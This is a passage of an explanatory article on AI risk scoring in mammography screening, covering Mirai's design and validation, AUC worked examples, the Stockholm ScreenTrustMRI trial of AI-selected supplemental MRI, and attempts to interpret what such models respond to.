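False alarms are common enough to study in live screening. In the earlier example of a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, about 50 in every 1,000 women get a false flag, so each group would need about 7,100 women to produce 353 false flags. But the same classifier misses a cancer in only 0.6 of every 1,000 women. To collect 353 missed cancers, each group would need about 590,000 women, more than took part in all of PRAIM. Researchers would have to gather missed cancers from past screening and mix them into a reader study, with enough ordinary cases that radiologists don't expect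 errors.

Ud Din and colleagues call for large trials at several hospitals, with a long follow-up and an analysis fixed in advance. None of the studies they reviewed examined whether clinicians learn over time when to distrust an AI, or whether they stop reading its explanations once they are used to them.

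## What reason can be given when doctors see nothing in the image

A radiologist can check a flagged lump by looking at it again, but some AI models also give high scores to mammograms that look normal. Suppose two radiologists had found nothing wrong with the 58-year-old's mammogram, and the software had still ranked her among the women most likely to have an undetected cancer. They would have no margin or calcification to discuss with her, and nothing in the image to help them decide whether the software was wrong.

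Cancers found soon after a normal mammogram, called interval cancers, vary in how visible they were on that mammogram. Researchers in Spain reviewed 1,012 of them, and the Stockholm radiologist Fredrik Strand reports their figures (Strand (2026), in *Forskningsrapport*). Radiologists had missed a visible cancer in 23.2% of cases, and another 17.2% had shown only minimal signs. In 48.2% the cancer had not yet appeared, and 11.3% did not show up on mammograms at all. A second look might have helped with the first two groups, about 40% of the total, but not with the rest.

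### What Mirai predicts

Mirai, which Adam Yala and colleagues published in 2021, estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer for each of the next five years. *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis* describes its stages. An image network turns each of the four standard views into numbers, and a second stage combines them. A third estimates the woman's risk factors, so Mirai can work from the images alone. The last stage starts from a base value $b$ and adds an amount $h$ for each year:

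$$\text{risk within } k \text{ years} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+h_1+\dots+h_k)}}, \qquad h_i \ge 0$$

If the total is −4 after one year and −3 after five, her risk is 1.8% within a year and 4.7% within five. Because $h$ can't be negative, the predicted risk never falls as the period gets longer.

Researchers usually judge such models by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen woman who later develops cancer has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who doesn't. Suppose Anna and Beth score 0.9 and 0.4 and later develop cancer, while three women who stay healthy score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing Anna and Beth with each of the healthy women gives six pairs. Anna scores higher than all three healthy women and Beth scores higher than two, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

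A second model that gave Anna 0.4 and Beth 0.9 would have the same AUC, but at a threshold of 0.7, the first model would flag only Anna and the second only Beth. Models with equal AUCs can therefore flag different women for different reasons.

In tests on women from the United States, Sweden and Taiwan, Mirai scored 0.76 to 0.81 on the concordance index, which extends AUC to predictions over several years (*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*). Among Mexican women it scored only 0.63, according to *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*. On one manufacturer's machines it scored 0.55, though the confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 0.7.

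Mirai does better when the cancer is already visible. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* (Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 20,187 Swedish examinations alongside two versions of Transpara, one built to detect cancer and one to predict it.

| AUC for picking out | Mirai | Transpara Detection | Transpara Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
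| All cancers diagnosed within two years, including those found at screening | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Interval cancers only, after a normal result | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Cancers diagnosed after at least one more screening, up to seven years later | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Among women whose images showed nothing to radiologists, Mirai scored a woman with cancer higher than a woman without it about three times in four. A high AUC for one-year risk can hide how well the model does on such cases, because it may include many cancers that a radiologist would find anyway.

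### A trial of MRI after a normal mammogram

The ScreenTrustMRI trial in Stockholm tested whether acting on such a score helps women. It used a different tool, AISmartDensity, which Strand and colleagues developed. The tool averages three component scores: one for signs of cancer, one for how easily the tissue is estimated to hide a tumour, and one for predicted future risk.

The tool rated 4,555 of 59,810 women with normal mammograms as high-risk, according to Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*. Of these, 1,315 joined the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 663 to be offered magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which finds tumours that mammograms miss, and 652 to receive ordinary screening.

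Radiologists in Stockholm called back 95 of the 559 women who had the MRI. Of those 95, 36 were diagnosed with cancer, 35 had a biopsy that found none, and 24 had no biopsy and had not completed their follow-up when Strand and colleagues reported these results in 2024. The diagnosis rate was 64 per 1,000 women scanned, compared with 16.5 per 1,000 in DENSE, a Dutch trial that selected women with extremely dense breasts.

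The main results came out on 30 November 2026. The researchers counted a cancer as detected late if it was an interval cancer, had an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm or had spread to the lymph nodes. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that, over 27 months, 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI had a cancer detected late, compared with 4.8 per 1,000 with MRI. In groups of this size, that is about 17 women without MRI and 3 with it.

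The figure for the MRI group seems to leave out cancers that the extra scan found, since three of those had already spread to lymph nodes and about a quarter measured at least 17 mm. This makes MRI look somewhat better than it was. But interval cancers alone fell by 19.4 per 1,000, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on how the researchers counted large tumours.

MRI found 36 cancers and prevented about 14 late detections. Later screening would probably have caught many of the others in time, and some might never have caused harm. It is too early to know whether the scans save lives. The tool has no regulatory approval, and the researchers have tested it only on one manufacturer's machines.

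Women with a high score received an invitation letter and written information about the trial, and those who joined gave written consent. Strand and colleagues don't quote the letter, so readers can't tell how it explained the score. Another 282 eligible women never received an invitation because the hospital processed their images too late.

There is less evidence of this kind for Mirai. *AI (Mirai)-guided supplemental MRI to find breast cancer in women* describes a trial that offers MRI to women with normal mammograms whom Mirai ranks in the top 3% for two-year risk. Every participant gets the scan, so the trial can measure cancers found and false alarms, but it has no randomised comparison group to show what would have happened without MRI.

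### What Mirai responds to

*Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting* calls Mirai largely a black box and says it isn't clear why the model performs well. Rudin's group at Duke tried to find out by building a simpler model that makes similar predictions.

Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, kept Mirai's image network and replaced the later stages with a comparison of the left and right breasts. The new model estimates risk from local differences between them, so a radiologist can see which area raised the score. Its AUC was 0.79 at one year and 0.66 at five years, compared with 0.84 and 0.71 for Mirai. The researchers concluded that local differences between the breasts were "a key to Mirai's reasoning".

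AsymMirai predicts cancer almost as well as Mirai from differences between the breasts alone. Mirai itself may not use those differences, because models with similar AUCs can work differently, as with Anna and Beth.

The simpler model is also only partly interpretable. It can show a radiologist where the breasts differ, but it measures the difference using unlabelled numbers from the image network. She may compare both places and see no difference that matters.

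Mirai may respond to calcifications too. In the detection test by Wang and colleagues, Mirai had an AUC of 0.95 for cancers confined to the ducts, which often show up as calcifications, and 0.87 for invasive cancers. This is weak evidence, because radiologists had found 79% of the cancers confined to the ducts at screening, compared with 71% of the invasive ones, so the former may have been easier to see.

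An experiment on Mirai itself would be better evidence. An engineer could take a mammogram with a high score and replace the less suspicious breast with a mirror image of the other, which removes the asymmetry but keeps any early tumour. If the score fell even though the image now contained the suspicious tissue twice, the asymmetry must have mattered. To test calcifications, she could replace them with ordinary tissue and compare the effect on the score with that of similar changes elsewhere in the image. These experiments would work even if no radiologist could see anything wrong with the original image, which is an advantage of the causal view in this case.

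Visible signs such as calcifications are less likely to explain predictions made several years ahead. Pesapane and colleagues suggest that Mirai may instead use features spread through the tissue that appear before anything a radiologist would recognise. If so, a heat map would mark tissue the radiologist has already judged normal, and a written explanation would have to describe something she has no name for. A vision-language model might name a familiar finding anyway, since all four models Sharma and colleagues tested reported disease without being shown an X-ray.

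### Whether the trial result is reason enough

People who think tested accuracy is enough can answer that the 58-year-old doesn't need to know what the software responded to. Her doctor could tell her that, without the extra scan, about 26 in 1,000 women with high scores had a cancer detected late, compared with 5 in 1,000 of those offered it. Among women with low scores, the figure was just under 3 in 1,000. The doctor could add that the scan led to a cancer diagnosis in about 6% of women, and that 17% needed more tests. She could use these figures to decide whether to have the scan.

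This answer is convincing partly because the score leads only to a scan. If the MRI shows a mass, a radiologist can describe it and a biopsy can establish what it is, so the doctor has ordinary medical reasons before offering treatment. The score mattered even less in *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, where Mirai selected women for a faster service but did not guide how radiologists read their images.

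Critics can reply that both the patient and her doctor have to take the score on trust. A radiologist can dismiss a flag on a lump that is plainly a cyst, but she has no grounds for dismissing a flag when she sees nothing in the image. If the score came from the texture that the clinic's X-ray machine gives its images, she couldn't tell by looking at the mammogram. And if the MRI is normal, as it was for 83% of the women scanned, nobody can tell the patient whether her high score was a mistake or an early warning.

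The Swedish trial, however, gives a patient more than trust to rely on. She could ask whether it included women like her and the type of machine her clinic uses. The hospital could also tell her which of the tool's three parts had raised her score: the one for signs of cancer, the one for hidden tumours or the one for future risk. For 16 of the 36 women with cancer, one of the last two gave a higher score than the part for signs of cancer. If the reason was that her tissue could hide a tumour, a radiologist could look at the mammogram and say whether they agreed. Mirai's output doesn't separate these reasons.

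The criticism is much stronger when a score leads to less testing. A screening programme might invite low-scoring women less often, and they would have no MRI to reveal a mistake. If the trial's rates applied to everyone whom AISmartDensity scored, about 120 late detections would occur among the 4,555 high-risk women without MRI, and about 160 among the other 55,255. Most late detections would be in women with reassuring scores, because there are so many more of them. A woman in that group might never learn that software had influenced her care, or have a chance to object.

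### Whether the AI has found a new sign

Explaining these scores may be more useful to researchers than to the patient. If a model has learned to recognise something that radiologists overlook, a good description of it could teach them a new sign. Breast density is a loose precedent. Radiologists can see dense tissue, which is not a tumour, and women who have it face up to twice the average risk of breast cancer.

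AsymMirai's results suggest that one reason could be a persistent asymmetry too slight to concern a radiologist. In 183 patients, the model repeatedly highlighted the same tissue over time, and its three-year AUC in that group was 0.92. Radiologists already treat asymmetry as a possible sign of cancer. The new claim would be that even a slight asymmetry can predict cancer years ahead if it persists. The group was small, and researchers would have to find the same result in other women.

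Models trained on visible tumours may be poor at revealing new signs of cancer. Wang and colleagues point out that such models can focus on easily recognised lesions and miss subtler patterns in the tissue. Transpara Risk learned only from mammograms that radiologists had judged normal, and it has a separate score for breast texture. It also predicted interval cancers better than Mirai. But a texture score doesn't give doctors a reason until someone can describe what the texture looks like.

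To confirm a sign, researchers would first have to describe it well enough for radiologists to find it without the software and agree on which women have it. Radiologists who didn't know which women later developed cancer would then look for it in mammograms from other hospitals and machines. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 women had the sign, and 20 of those 1,000 developed cancer within two years, compared with 60 of the other 9,000. Women with the sign would have three times the risk (2% against 0.67%). If the difference disappeared when researchers compared women of the same age and breast density, the sign would add nothing to what doctors already knew from those two factors.

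A sign that passed this test would be a reason to think a woman was at higher risk, whether or not Mirai used it. Tissue samples might then show why it precedes cancer, and a trial could test whether women do better when radiologists act on it. To cite the sign as the reason for Mirai's score, someone would still have to change it in the image and see whether the score changed.

Strand and colleagues have planned a study that could show how much of what the tool detects is new to radiologists. Some of the mammograms in their trial looked subtly suspicious in hindsight, once MRI had revealed the cancer, so they want radiologists to reassess them all without knowing the MRI results. If the radiologists can pick out the women with cancer, the tool was partly responding to signs they could have seen the first time. If they can't, the images may contain signs that doctors don't yet know how to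 recognize.
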